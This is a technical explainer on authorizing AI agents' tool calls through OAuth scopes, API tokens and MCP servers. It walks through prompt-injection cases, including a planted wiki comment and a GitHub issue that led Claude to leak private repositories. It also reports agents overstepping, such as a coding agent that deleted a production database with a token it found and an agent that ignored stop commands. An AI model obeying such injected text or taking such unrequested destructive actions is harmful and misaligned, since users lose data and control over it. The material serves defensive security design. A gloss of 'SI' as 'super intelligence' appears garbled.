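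New designs are easier to justify when an agent works across companies, because SPIFFE relies on knowledge of the machines involved and Atlassian cannot inspect Ana's laptop. South's longer-term options include federations, in which organisations agree to trust each other's identifiers, and portable identities, in which each agent holds its own cryptographic keys. Portable identities would need no central identity provider, but a service would still have to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar agent.

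NIST's work on guidance is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed the project in February. Its questions for industry included which metadata define an agent's identity and whether that identity should persist or last for one task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. For run 52 of Writing Agent, how long the identity lasts determines whether an investigator can connect today's edit with one from last week.

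In a March reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the detailed results that agents and users expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

In October, NIST published ten design principles based on more than 600 responses to the concept paper. Agents should be distinct from the people they work for and traceable to whoever launched them, and they should not be able to alter the record of their actions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle. The project was still collecting comments in November, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,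 its page on the site of NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) NIST plans to test example systems and publish a practice guide.

### A perfect record of a bad call

Even if all of this works, Writing Agent could still obey the stranger's comment and make the page public by turning on its public link. The log would correctly show that run 52 acted for Ana on a job from the planning agent, but it would not show the commenter, who never held a token or called the server. To find the cause, an investigator would have to compare the log with the comments on the page and the conversation on Ana's computer, and the wiki's operator may never have received that conversation.

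The record also helps only if somebody looks at it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes how one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and nobody noticed for 72 days. The piece advises organisations to rely on logs from the system that received the action and to treat an agent's own account as a claim. Atlassian's audit log is the kind it recommends, because Atlassian's server writes it, not the agent.

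A separate identity lets an administrator who has found the entry for run 52 shut down that run and leave the others working. To prevent the public link, the server would have needed a rule that let Writing Agent edit text but not publish pages. The server could have used the `act` claim to identify which agent the rule applied to, but someone would still have had to write the rule.

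## What do scopes allow and forbid at run time?

Separate scopes for editing and publishing could let Writing Agent edit text without letting it publish pages, but Atlassian uses a single scope for both. If Ana is allowed to turn on public links, an agent with her token and that scope can correct the date in her maintenance notice and also make the notice accessible to people outside the company.

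### Authority and task

An agent's authority has three limits: the scopes on its token, the permissions of the account behind the token, and the tools that an administrator has enabled. Each limit allows a set of actions, where an action is one complete call, including the page it affects and the text it inserts. The agent can carry out only the actions that all three limits allow, so its authority, *A*, is the intersection of the three sets:

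```text
A = (covered by the scopes) ∩ (permitted to the account) ∩ (enabled by the administrator)
```

Let *T* be the actions that the task needs. Ana's correction needs two, reading the notice and replacing "12 May" with "19 May" in it. If either is outside *A*, the agent can't finish the job. The actions in *A* but outside *T* are the agent's excess authority:

```text
excess = A − T
```

Suppose the token has the Confluence read and write scopes, Ana may edit and share the notice, and the administrator has allowed agents to read and write in both Confluence and Jira. Some possible actions then sort as follows:

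| Action | Do the scopes cover it? | May Ana do it? | Has the administrator enabled it? | In *A*? | In *T*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct the date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite the rest of the notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turn on the notice's public link | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edit a page that Ana can only read | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
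| Edit a Jira issue | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Rewriting the notice and turning on its public link are excess actions, and none of the three limits prevents them. Whether they happen depends on which tool calls the model proposes and on any further control, such as a confirmation prompt in the host application.

### What one Confluence scope covers

Atlassian sorts its tools into permission groups, most of which have their own scope. In the list dated 2 November 2026, the scope `write:confluence:agent-interface` covers 40 tools. Ana's correction needs one of them, `updateConfluenceContent`. With the same scope, the agent can also call `enableConfluencePublicLink` or `replaceConfluenceContentPermissions`, which replaces all the permissions set on a page. It can also move and archive pages.

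The group also includes `addConfluenceContentSuggestions`, which the agent could use to add the new date as a suggestion instead, presumably for someone to accept or reject. But no scope covers suggestions alone, so any token that lets an agent suggest a change also lets it make the change.

Other Atlassian products have equally broad write scopes:

| Scope | A routine action | A more serious action under the same scope |
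|---|---|---|
| `write:confluence:agent-interface` | Correct a paragraph | Replace all of a page's permissions |
| `write:bitbucket:agent-interface` | Comment on a pull request | Merge the pull request |
| `write:loom:agent-interface` | Change a video's title | Make the video public |

Jira's scopes are more finely divided than Confluence's. Its three tools for permanent deletion have a separate scope and group, and so do the tools for creating Jira spaces and changing their settings. These scopes and groups are off until an administrator enables them. Atlassian could presumably have treated Confluence's permission and public-link tools the same way.

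A scope for `updateConfluenceContent` alone would still give the agent much more access than it needs. If Ana has permission to edit 3,000 pages, the agent could write any text on any of them, when its task is to change one date on one page.

### Reducing the excess, and how it can grow

The account's permissions are often the easiest of the three limits to tighten. An administrator could create a service account that can edit pages in only one Confluence space, and give the agent a key for that account. The agent could not then change pages elsewhere, however broad its scopes, but it could still rewrite the wrong page inside that space.

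The administrator's switches are less precise. Atlassian lets an organisation's administrator allow or block reading, writing and searching, for all apps or individual ones. A blocked agent gets an error that names the missing permission, and changes take effect immediately. But each switch covers a whole group of actions, so the administrator can't use them to stop the agent from publishing pages through public links without blocking all writing in Confluence, including Ana's correction.

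An agent's authority can also grow without anyone approving the change. When an administrator allows writing, Atlassian by default also allows any write permissions it adds later, so a new product could become available to agents without a review. The agent's token would still need the new product's scope. A new tool in an existing group might not need a new scope, because each tool inherits its group's access and Atlassian designed the server so that users don't have to reconnect when tools are added. Ana might approve a scope that covers 40 tools, and a few months later the same scope might cover 45.

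The common mistakes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* include silently changing what a scope means, using scopes that cover everything, and bundling unrelated permissions to avoid asking the user again later. Such bundles also make logs less useful, because it is hard to tell from a single broad scope what the user wanted from each operation.

### The same scope through OAuth and an API token

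Suppose Ana connects one agent through the consent flow and another with a personal API token, and gives both the Confluence read and write scopes. Both agents act with her permissions, and both are subject to the administrator's choice of permission groups. Either one could rewrite the notice or publish it. The excess is almost the same, but a few of Atlassian's controls depend on the route:

| Control | Consent flow | API token |
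|---|---|---|
| Restriction to one Atlassian site | Usually | No |
| List of permitted AI tool domains | Applies | Does not apply |
| Policy that stops agents from reading chosen content | Applies | Does not apply |
| List of permitted IP addresses | Applies | Applies |
| Policy on other organisations' Atlassian sites | Applies | Applies |
| Tools available only by this route | Jira Align, code search and Teams | None |

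The site restriction matters only if Ana can use more than one site. She typically approves one of them in the consent flow, and Atlassian checks that each request is for that site.

The domain list does not limit what a permitted AI tool does after it connects. According to Atlassian, the server checks the IP list when an agent calls a tool. A user at a blocked address may therefore see the consent screen and approve the agent, but every tool call will then fail.

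The content policy is probably the most important difference for a company with confidential pages. Atlassian lets an administrator prevent agents from reading particular Jira and Confluence content, even if the user can open it in a browser. The policy can cover a whole site, a single item or, for customers on a higher subscription tier, all content with a certain classification. An agent that requests a covered Jira issue receives a reply that the issue does not exist or that the agent lacks permission. Atlassian enforces these policies only for OAuth, so an agent with Ana's API token could read the same issue. An administrator who relies on the policy would also have to turn off API tokens.

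In June, Atlassian allowed access to Jira Service Management and Bitbucket only with API tokens, but in the November list both are also available through OAuth. An agent that connects through OAuth can now use slightly more tools than one with an API token, because Atlassian does not offer every scope on the page where users create tokens.

None of these differences helps with the maintenance notice itself, because it is an ordinary page on the site that Ana approved.

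### When the token lacks a scope

An OAuth client can start with few scopes and request more when the agent needs them. Suppose Ana first connected Writing Agent to look things up, and its token has only `pages:read`. When the agent tries to correct the date, the tool server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="pages:write",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
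  error_description="Editing a page requires write access"
```

This reply is a *scope challenge*. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the client should respond with a *step-up authorisation flow*. It reads the missing scope from the header, adds it to the scopes it requested before, and begins a new authorisation request for the combined set:

```text
requested before:      pages:read
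named in the 403:      pages:write
requested this time:   pages:read pages:write
```

If Ana approves, the client receives a new token and sends the edit again. The client should limit its retries so that a request that keeps failing doesn't repeatedly send Ana to the browser.

The client has to combine the old and new scopes because the server may list only what the current operation needs. If the client requested `pages:write` alone, it could edit the page but no longer read it. At the next read, the server would require `pages:read`, the client would request that alone, and the following edit would fail. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* reports that the company ran into this endless loop with a client that replaced its old scopes with the new ones. The specification did not yet define whether clients should combine scopes.

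Earlier guidance recommended that the server include the client's existing scopes in its challenge. MCP's maintainers then made the client responsible for combining existing and newly required scopes, partly because a server cannot always get a complete list of what a token allows. Both approaches remain in use. In May, SamMorrowDrums (2026) wrote in *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* that GitHub's server would keep sending the combined set at least until Visual Studio Code combined the scopes itself.

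Combining scopes tends to increase the agent's authority. Writing Agent still has `pages:write` after the date correction, and nothing in the step-up flow removes it. SamMorrowDrums asked whether a client should drop the extra scopes when the user has to sign in again from the start, and warned that different software kits might handle this differently. The July revision tells clients to keep earlier scopes when they request authorisation again, but does not specify when to drop them.

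Servers can also request more permissions than they need. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends that a challenge include related scopes that are often used together, because this sends the user to the browser less often. It also gives the agent permissions before any task needs them.

### What a scope challenge can catch

Scope challenges are most useful if the scopes separate routine actions from unusual ones. The stranger's comment, for example, tells AI assistants to turn on the notice's public link. If `pages:write` covers public links, Writing Agent can do this without another request to Ana, because it already has that scope for her correction. If the wiki has a separate `pages:publish` scope, the server refuses the call and the client asks Ana to approve publishing. She asked only for a new date, so she has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong.

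The consent screen would show her the scope but not the individual call. If she approved the scope to publish one page, the agent could later publish others without asking her.

This protection also requires a client that can handle the challenge. In February 2026, a user of the editor Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the program gave no way to approve another scope during a session. The user had to log out completely and go through consent again. This is one person's report about one version, and Cursor may have changed since. If adding a scope later means starting over, users have a reason to grant every scope at the start.

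Some clients still request every scope at the start. Under MCP, if the server's first refusal lists no scopes, the client should request all those in the server's metadata. The reasoning is that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes a wiki or a database needs, so the authorization server and the user should decide. This works if the metadata lists only a basic set, as intended. If it lists every scope the server has, the client requests them all at once, and step-up authorization is rarely needed afterward.

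An agent with an API token can't use this flow, because there is no consent screen to return to. Its owner has to change the token's scopes, where the service allows it, or create another token. An unattended job that uses client credentials may stop or try to step up. If it tries, the authorization server has to decide without a user.

A scope challenge is also unsuitable when the server only needs to confirm that Ana is still at the keyboard. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, points out that MCP has standardised a response for missing scopes but not for this case. A server that used a scope challenge to make Ana sign in again would give the agent more permissions.

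### How GitHub handles different tokens

GitHub's tool server handles scopes differently for each type of credential. With a *classic* personal access token, the server looks up the token's scopes through GitHub's API at startup and hides the tools that need other scopes. A *fine-grained* token lists particular repositories and permissions but has no OAuth scopes to look up, so the agent sees all the tools. With OAuth, the server also shows all the tools, and it sends a scope challenge when the agent needs a scope the token lacks.

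| Credential | Tools the agent sees | What stops a call without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Classic token | Mostly those its scopes cover | GitHub's API, if the agent or someone else tries the operation |
| Fine-grained token | All | GitHub's API |
| OAuth access token | All | A scope challenge, which the user can approve |

The length of the tool list is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do. An agent with a fine-grained token for one repository may see the complete list, although most calls would fail. An agent with a classic token that has the broad `repo` scope may see a shorter list but be able to change every repository that the token's owner can change.

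Hiding tools is meant to reduce clutter and avoid calls that are bound to fail. According to GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering*, if the server can't determine a classic token's scopes, for example because of a network problem, it logs a warning and shows every tool. GitHub's API still enforces the token's permissions, so this is not the serious flaw it would be in an access control. The server checks the scopes only when it starts, so someone who changes them has to restart it to correct the list.

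### A hidden tool is not a forbidden one

Because `tools/list` and `tools/call` are separate requests, a client can call a tool that the server never listed for it. If a server filtered the list but did not check calls, any client that knew or guessed a hidden tool's name could use it. Someone who stole a GitHub token could also bypass the tool server, because the token works directly with GitHub's API.

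Tool lists can be out of date too. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has required servers to tell clients how long a tool list stays fresh, so that clients can store it and ask less often. If a server sets this to one hour and an administrator blocks writing ten minutes after the client fetches the list, the model may still see the update tool for another 50 minutes. The server has to refuse the calls themselves for the block to take effect immediately, as Atlassian says its blocks do.

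Atlassian's server leaves some tools out of the first list even when the agent has permission to run them. For example, `enableConfluencePublicLink` is not among the primary tools, but an agent can find it through `discover` and then run it.

Hiding tools probably still reduces mistakes, because a model is less likely to propose a tool it has never seen. The Agentic AI Foundation gives an example from GitHub's automated workflows that combines a short tool list with actual restrictions. A gateway limits which tools the agent sees, the tool server runs in read-only mode, and a separate job with its own permissions carries out any changes. The foundation advises operators to enforce scopes somewhere they control and not to rely on the agent's good behaviour.

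### Does either route control tool calls?

Permit.io argues in *Authentication vs. Authorization in MCP* that neither OAuth nor an API token alone performs "fine-grained, per-resource business authorization at tool invocation time". It says a company that relies on them is "governing identity but not behavior". Permit.io sells a gateway that makes these authorisation decisions, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

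The second statement is too strong if taken literally. A server that enforces scopes checks them on every request. If Writing Agent has only `pages:read`, it cannot edit any page, whatever call the model generates. At the time of each call, Confluence also checks whether Ana may edit the particular page named in it. That check is part of Confluence, not OAuth or the API token, but it applies to an agent that connects by either route.

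Scopes can also be more specific than Atlassian's. The MCP specification says that a server may work out the required scopes from a request's arguments and context. An invented wiki could use rules like these:

```text
update_page, page in the team space          pages:write
update_page, page in the operations space    pages:write pages:operations
set_public_link, enabled = true              pages:publish
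set_public_link, enabled = false             pages:write
```

The same tool then needs different scopes depending on the page, or on whether the agent is turning a link on or off. This is per-call authorisation using only ordinary OAuth scopes. The same rules could work with a scoped API token, although the agent could not request a missing scope. *MCP02:2025*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, similarly recommends a code scope that allows changes only to branches whose names begin with `feature/`, instead of one that covers the whole repository.

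The specification permits such rules but doesn't require them, and published designs tend to be simpler. Atlassian assigns scopes to groups of tools, and a few tools need a second scope. SamMorrowDrums's proposal for MCP's official TypeScript kit, which was still open in late May 2026, lets developers set scopes for each tool. The kit checks them before the tool starts, because once the tool is running, the server has already committed to an HTTP status code and can't change it to 403. A check made while the tool is running, such as whether a page is confidential, therefore can't trigger a scope challenge.

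If a tool required two scopes, an early version of this proposal accepted a token with either one. A reviewer noticed the mistake, and SamMorrowDrums changed the rule to require both.

Very narrow scopes also have a drawback. To limit Writing Agent to the maintenance notice, the wiki would need a scope for that page, and a company that did this for all 3,000 of its pages would need 3,000 scopes. Richer forms of authorisation request can describe a single page without a separate scope, but even a token for one page would let the agent write any text on it.

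Permit.io gives the example of a service account for software releases that can change 50 repositories when the current job needs only one. Permit.io is right that a valid token doesn't remove the excess access to the other 49, but an administrator could do so by limiting the account to one repository. The example therefore supports tighter account permissions more than a new layer of control, unless the account needs different repositories for different jobs.

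A scope check can use the token, the tool, the arguments, and the current permissions and settings, but it can't use the task, *T*, because neither an OAuth token nor an API token contains it. Suppose Ana asks Writing Agent to change the maintenance date to 19 May, and it sends the edit. On another day, she asks it only to summarise the notice, but a stranger has left a comment telling it to make the same change, and it sends an identical call. If the token and permissions are the same, a scope check must allow both calls or refuse both.

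This holds for both API tokens and OAuth. Model Context Protocol's security guidance partly supports Permit.io's claim, since it lists assuming that a token's scopes are sufficient without further authorisation logic on the server as a mistake. Permit.io's later article, *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, states the claim more carefully. It describes OAuth as a framework for delegated access and says that deciding whether each action should run requires policy enforcement beyond scopes.

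Permit.io's gateway doesn't automatically identify the task either. It sits between the client and Atlassian's server, and can base its decisions on who delegated the work, which agent is acting, which workflow is running and what the request is for, which Permit.io calls "declared or inferred workflow intent". If the agent declares the intent itself after reading the stranger's comment, the declaration may be as wrong as the call. A rule that forbids public links in the operations space avoids this problem because it applies regardless of intent.

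## What went wrong when agents held valid credentials?

An agent's excess authority can lead to harm in three ways. The agent may take a harmful step on its own, it may follow text that an attacker wrote, or a thief may copy its credential and use it without the agent. All three have documented examples, although the clearest example of a misled agent is a demonstration on test data. In every example, the service accepted a valid credential.

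We can only infer from the published accounts whether the other login route, a narrower scope or a check on the particular call would have prevented the harm in each case, because nobody has rerun these events with different controls.

### PocketOS: a deletion nobody asked for

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as a coding agent, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing.

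According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in *staging*, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a Railway API token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a deletion request directly to Railway's API. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

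The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane confirmed that Railway later recovered the data, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated this explanation after the deletion, so it may not describe what led to the call.

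Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane says he created the token only to manage web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He also says Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, for one workspace or for one project and environment, and says that this token had access to the whole account. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

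Both may be partly right. Railway's list shows that tokens can be limited by project and environment, contrary to what Crane said, but none of the listed tokens that users create by hand is limited to one kind of operation. If Crane needed the token to manage domains on the live site, a token for that environment alone could presumably still have deleted the database. Limiting the token to managing domains would have prevented the deletion.

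OAuth might not have stopped the agent at PocketOS. Railway runs a tool server with an OAuth consent flow, in which the user chooses the workspaces and projects the agent may use. The client gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that an agent therefore can't "go rogue". But the agent at PocketOS used a token it found on the computer, and it could have done the same while connected to the tool server through OAuth. Switching to OAuth would have helped only if PocketOS had also revoked the old token.

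The agent called Railway's API directly, so a rule in the tool server could not have stopped the request. The API could have required confirmation before deleting a volume, or Cursor could have blocked the command before it ran. Cursor advertises protection against destructive commands, and Crane says PocketOS's project rules also forbade them. At least some of these rules were instructions to the model, which did not follow them.

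Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. The delay gives someone two days to notice and undo a bad call, whichever credential the agent used, but it doesn't prevent the call.

### GitHub: an agent misled by a stranger's text

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates what can happen when an attacker misleads an agent, which did not occur in Crane's case. The company's researchers connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's tool server through a test account with a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal information.

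Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers put instructions for an agent in an issue on a game's public repository, then asked Claude to look at the open issues there. Claude followed the instructions, read the user's private repositories, and put what it found into a proposed change to the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

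The agent could read the private repositories because the tool server worked with the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. Invariant Labs does not say whether the server used an API token or OAuth. The choice probably made no difference, since either could have given the same access, and the user had knowingly connected the agent.

A token limited to the game's repository would have kept the agent from reading the private data, and the request in the demonstration needed only that repository. Invariant Labs objects that such limits are often too rigid for agents, which may be true of an agent that works on many projects.

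Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. A user who had asked about a game could have stopped the leak by refusing a request to read a private repository. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product enforces. Under that rule, the agent could have read the game's issues, but its first call to a private repository would have failed.

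Such a rule has to take earlier calls into account. Reading a private repository and proposing a change to a public one are both ordinary actions. The harm came from doing both after reading a stranger's text. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The one-repository rule breaks this combination, but it would also stop a developer with a good reason to copy code between two projects.

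Invariant Labs calls its finding a critical vulnerability affecting GitHub's server, but says the server's code is not at fault and GitHub alone can't fix the problem with a patch. Similar attacks have continued to work. In April 2026, Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reported that researchers had misled three agents on GitHub into revealing API keys and access tokens. Anyone who stole those credentials could use them without the agent.

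### Drift: OAuth tokens stolen from a supplier

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies connect to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers and sales. Its owner, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to these companies' Salesforce data. In August 2025, someone stole those tokens and used them to export the data. The thief chose each query and sent it to Salesforce, so Drift's language model played no part in the theft. Drift is also not an MCP tool server.

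Google's investigators found that the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys, which could give access to other systems. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

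The Record reported that the thief had spent months exploring Salesloft's and Drift's systems before taking the tokens from Drift's Amazon Web Services environment. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) traces the route into that environment to secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub. However, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the thief got into its GitHub account or its cloud environment. SpecterOps adds that most customers probably saw Drift as another approved app, even though the security of their Salesforce data depended on Salesloft's cloud.

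On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

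If Salesloft had stored API tokens in the same place, the thief could have stolen those too. OAuth may have made the response easier, because the two companies could cut off Drift's access for every customer at once. With API tokens, each customer might have had to find and revoke its own.

Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss. The thief queried customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and some customers may not have needed Drift to read all of these. But a scope that let Drift do its job would still have let the thief read the records Drift needed.

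A confirmation prompt in Drift would not have stopped the thief, who reached the data without going through Drift. Salesforce would have had to check the requests. One query for customer records might look normal, but the volume of data and the source of the requests could have revealed the theft. Some requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address. A list of permitted IP addresses could have blocked these, provided Drift used known addresses.

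The same kind of theft has happened since. In April 2026, an attacker got into the hosting company Vercel through Context.ai, an outside company with OAuth access, according to Trend Micro. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed in June that a breach at the business intelligence company Klue had affected them through its Salesforce integration.

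### Composio: API keys and OAuth tokens in one theft

Composio connects agents to other services and stores credentials for its customers. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a breach on 21 May 2026 in which attackers took about 5,241 API keys and 5,001 GitHub OAuth tokens. These figures count stolen credentials, not the accounts the attackers then entered.

Accounts of the breach emphasise different steps, which could be parts of the same attack. Kapoor, writing for a security vendor, says it began with a stolen OAuth token for an employee's Gmail account, which let the attackers intercept sign-in links sent by email. Metorial, another vendor, emphasises malicious tool definitions and the systems in which Composio ran its tools.

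Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* says that Composio first indicated that Hatz was unaffected, but late that same day, 23 May, told all its users to replace their API keys and reset their connected accounts. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) says the breach affected GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of Hyperagent's customers.

Composio (2026) revoked the credentials it had confirmed as leaked and deleted all API keys created before late evening on 22 May. It restricted the remaining keys to IP addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the incident. It also stopped one of its interfaces from returning access tokens, even to customers who had turned off the setting that hid them.

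This case comes closest to a direct comparison of the two routes, because the attackers took thousands of API keys and thousands of OAuth tokens. The same store held both, so using only one kind would not have kept the attackers out. Narrower scopes could have limited what each credential gave access to, and GitHub or another service could have rejected calls from unfamiliar addresses.

Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026) warns that stolen OAuth tokens survive a password reset, so an employee who responds to a breach by changing a password may leave the thief connected. It also says these tokens don't expire, which is too general because access tokens normally do.

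Attackers have also attacked services that store static secrets for many customers. In October 2026, a breach at the coding-agent company OpenCode may have exposed the AI model API keys of 1.4% of the users of its Console service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. Days later, attackers broke into Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) says the attackers decrypted stored customer variables, which can include passwords and keys, from up to about 100,000 workspaces.

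### Different causes, different remedies

| Case | Who chose the action | Would the other route have prevented it? | Would a narrower scope? | Would a check on the call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent | Only if PocketOS had also revoked the old token | Yes, if limited to managing domains | Yes, in Railway's API or in Cursor |
| GitHub demonstration | The agent, following an attacker's text | No | Yes, if limited to the public repository | Yes, if it considered earlier calls or the user read the prompt |
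| Drift | A thief | No | It would have reduced the loss | Possibly, in Salesforce |
| Composio | A thief | No | It would have reduced the loss | Possibly, in each connected service |

All the answers in the last three columns are inferences. They suggest that what the credential could do and where someone had stored it mattered more in these cases than the choice between a consent flow and an API token.

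To limit theft, a company can store fewer credentials, give them short lifetimes and be ready to revoke them quickly. It can also use DPoP to bind tokens to a private key, but this would have helped at Drift only if Salesloft had also kept the keys out of the thief's reach. Improving the model's behavior would not have helped, because the thief didn't use a model.

Short token lifetimes and key binding offer little protection when an agent is misled, because it still makes its calls with a current token and the right key. Better protection comes from keeping private data away from an agent that reads strangers' text, or from blocking the calls that would send the data out.

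A filter for malicious text doesn't help when an agent oversteps without an attacker, because there is no malicious text to detect. Confirmation, delayed deletion and separate backups address the damage more directly. The company can also remove credentials from places where the agent might find them. A successful trial is only weak evidence that an agent will behave safely. According to 24 Kanal's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, first tried the agent OpenClaw on a test email account, where it worked properly. On her main Gmail account in February 2026, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and ignored her commands to stop.

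### Why these cases give no failure rate

Case reports show that a kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does. The security company Cyera, which has made one of the larger collections, reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that involved companies, according to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news article. The article reports 137 cases of real damage, 65 of them from deleted data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, so the two totals appear to use different definitions of damage.

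Calculating a rate from any of these counts would require knowing how many agents were running and how many calls they made. Prevented incidents are also much less visible than failures. If a token with narrow permissions had stopped the agent at PocketOS, the only trace might have been an error message in a log, and Crane would have had no reason to write about it.

Surveys of exposed credentials don't fill this gap. The security company Hush examined about 82,000 public configuration files and found secrets written directly into 12% of the places where a credential belongs. Of those secrets, 24% were of types that give broad access and, by design, never expire, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026). The token at PocketOS was also a broad, long-lived credential in a file. But Hush did not test the secrets, so some may no longer have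 worked.

Reports of these incidents can be wrong or out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists "significant data loss" but omits the later recovery. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that deleted about 48,000 files from a user's computer, but the story is based on a Reddit post that has disappeared.

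RIAMO reports Cyera's estimate that requiring a human to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 company cases. This is plausible for a deletion like the one at PocketOS. But Cyera was judging actions already known to be harmful, and we can't tell from its estimate how many people would have approved them at the time.

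## How can each tool call be authorised separately?

Checking each call separately might have stopped the deletion at PocketOS and the leak in the GitHub demonstration. This check requires two components. A *policy enforcement point* intercepts the call, requests a decision and enforces it. A *policy decision point* compares the call with a policy and returns "allow" or "deny". One program can contain both, but a company that separates them can use the same rules for several tool servers.

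*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should decide whether to authorise an action when the agent invokes the tool. It applies an older security principle called *complete mediation*, which requires a system to check every access at the point of use rather than rely on a broad credential granted at the start. In the paper's view, a valid credential does not show that the right person has authorised this action, for this task, in the present circumstances.

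An authorization server can decide whether to allow a call before it is made and issue a token for that one action. The tool server can instead request a decision when the call arrives, or the two servers can share the work.

### A token for one edit

*Rich Authorization Requests* (RAR), which the IETF has published as a Proposed Standard, let an OAuth client ask for something narrower than a scope. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give the example of a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. For Ana's correction, Writing Agent could send this in a parameter called `authorization_details`:

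```json
[
  {
    "type": "wiki_text_edit",
    "locations": ["https://mcp.example.com/mcp"],
    "actions": ["replace"],
    "identifier": "48213",
    "find": "Maintenance begins on 12 May.",
    "replace": "Maintenance begins on 19 May."
  }
]
```

The only required field is `type`, which determines what other fields the object may contain. The type invented here allows fields for the exact text to find and its replacement, so the consent screen can show Ana the exact edit. If she approves, the authorization server issues a token and makes the approved details available to the tool server, for example inside the token. The tool server compares each call with those details and refuses any that don't match, such as a call to turn on the notice's public link or edit page 48214.

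A careless request can still ask for too much, because the values in an object combine. Suppose an agent needs to read a page's permissions and write its text, and sends this:

```json
{
  "type": "wiki_page",
  "identifier": "48213",
  "actions": ["read", "write"],
  "datatypes": ["text", "permissions"]
}
```

The object covers every pairing of the actions and data types it lists, including writing the permissions. To avoid requesting that access, the client should send one object for read access to the permissions and another for write access to the text.

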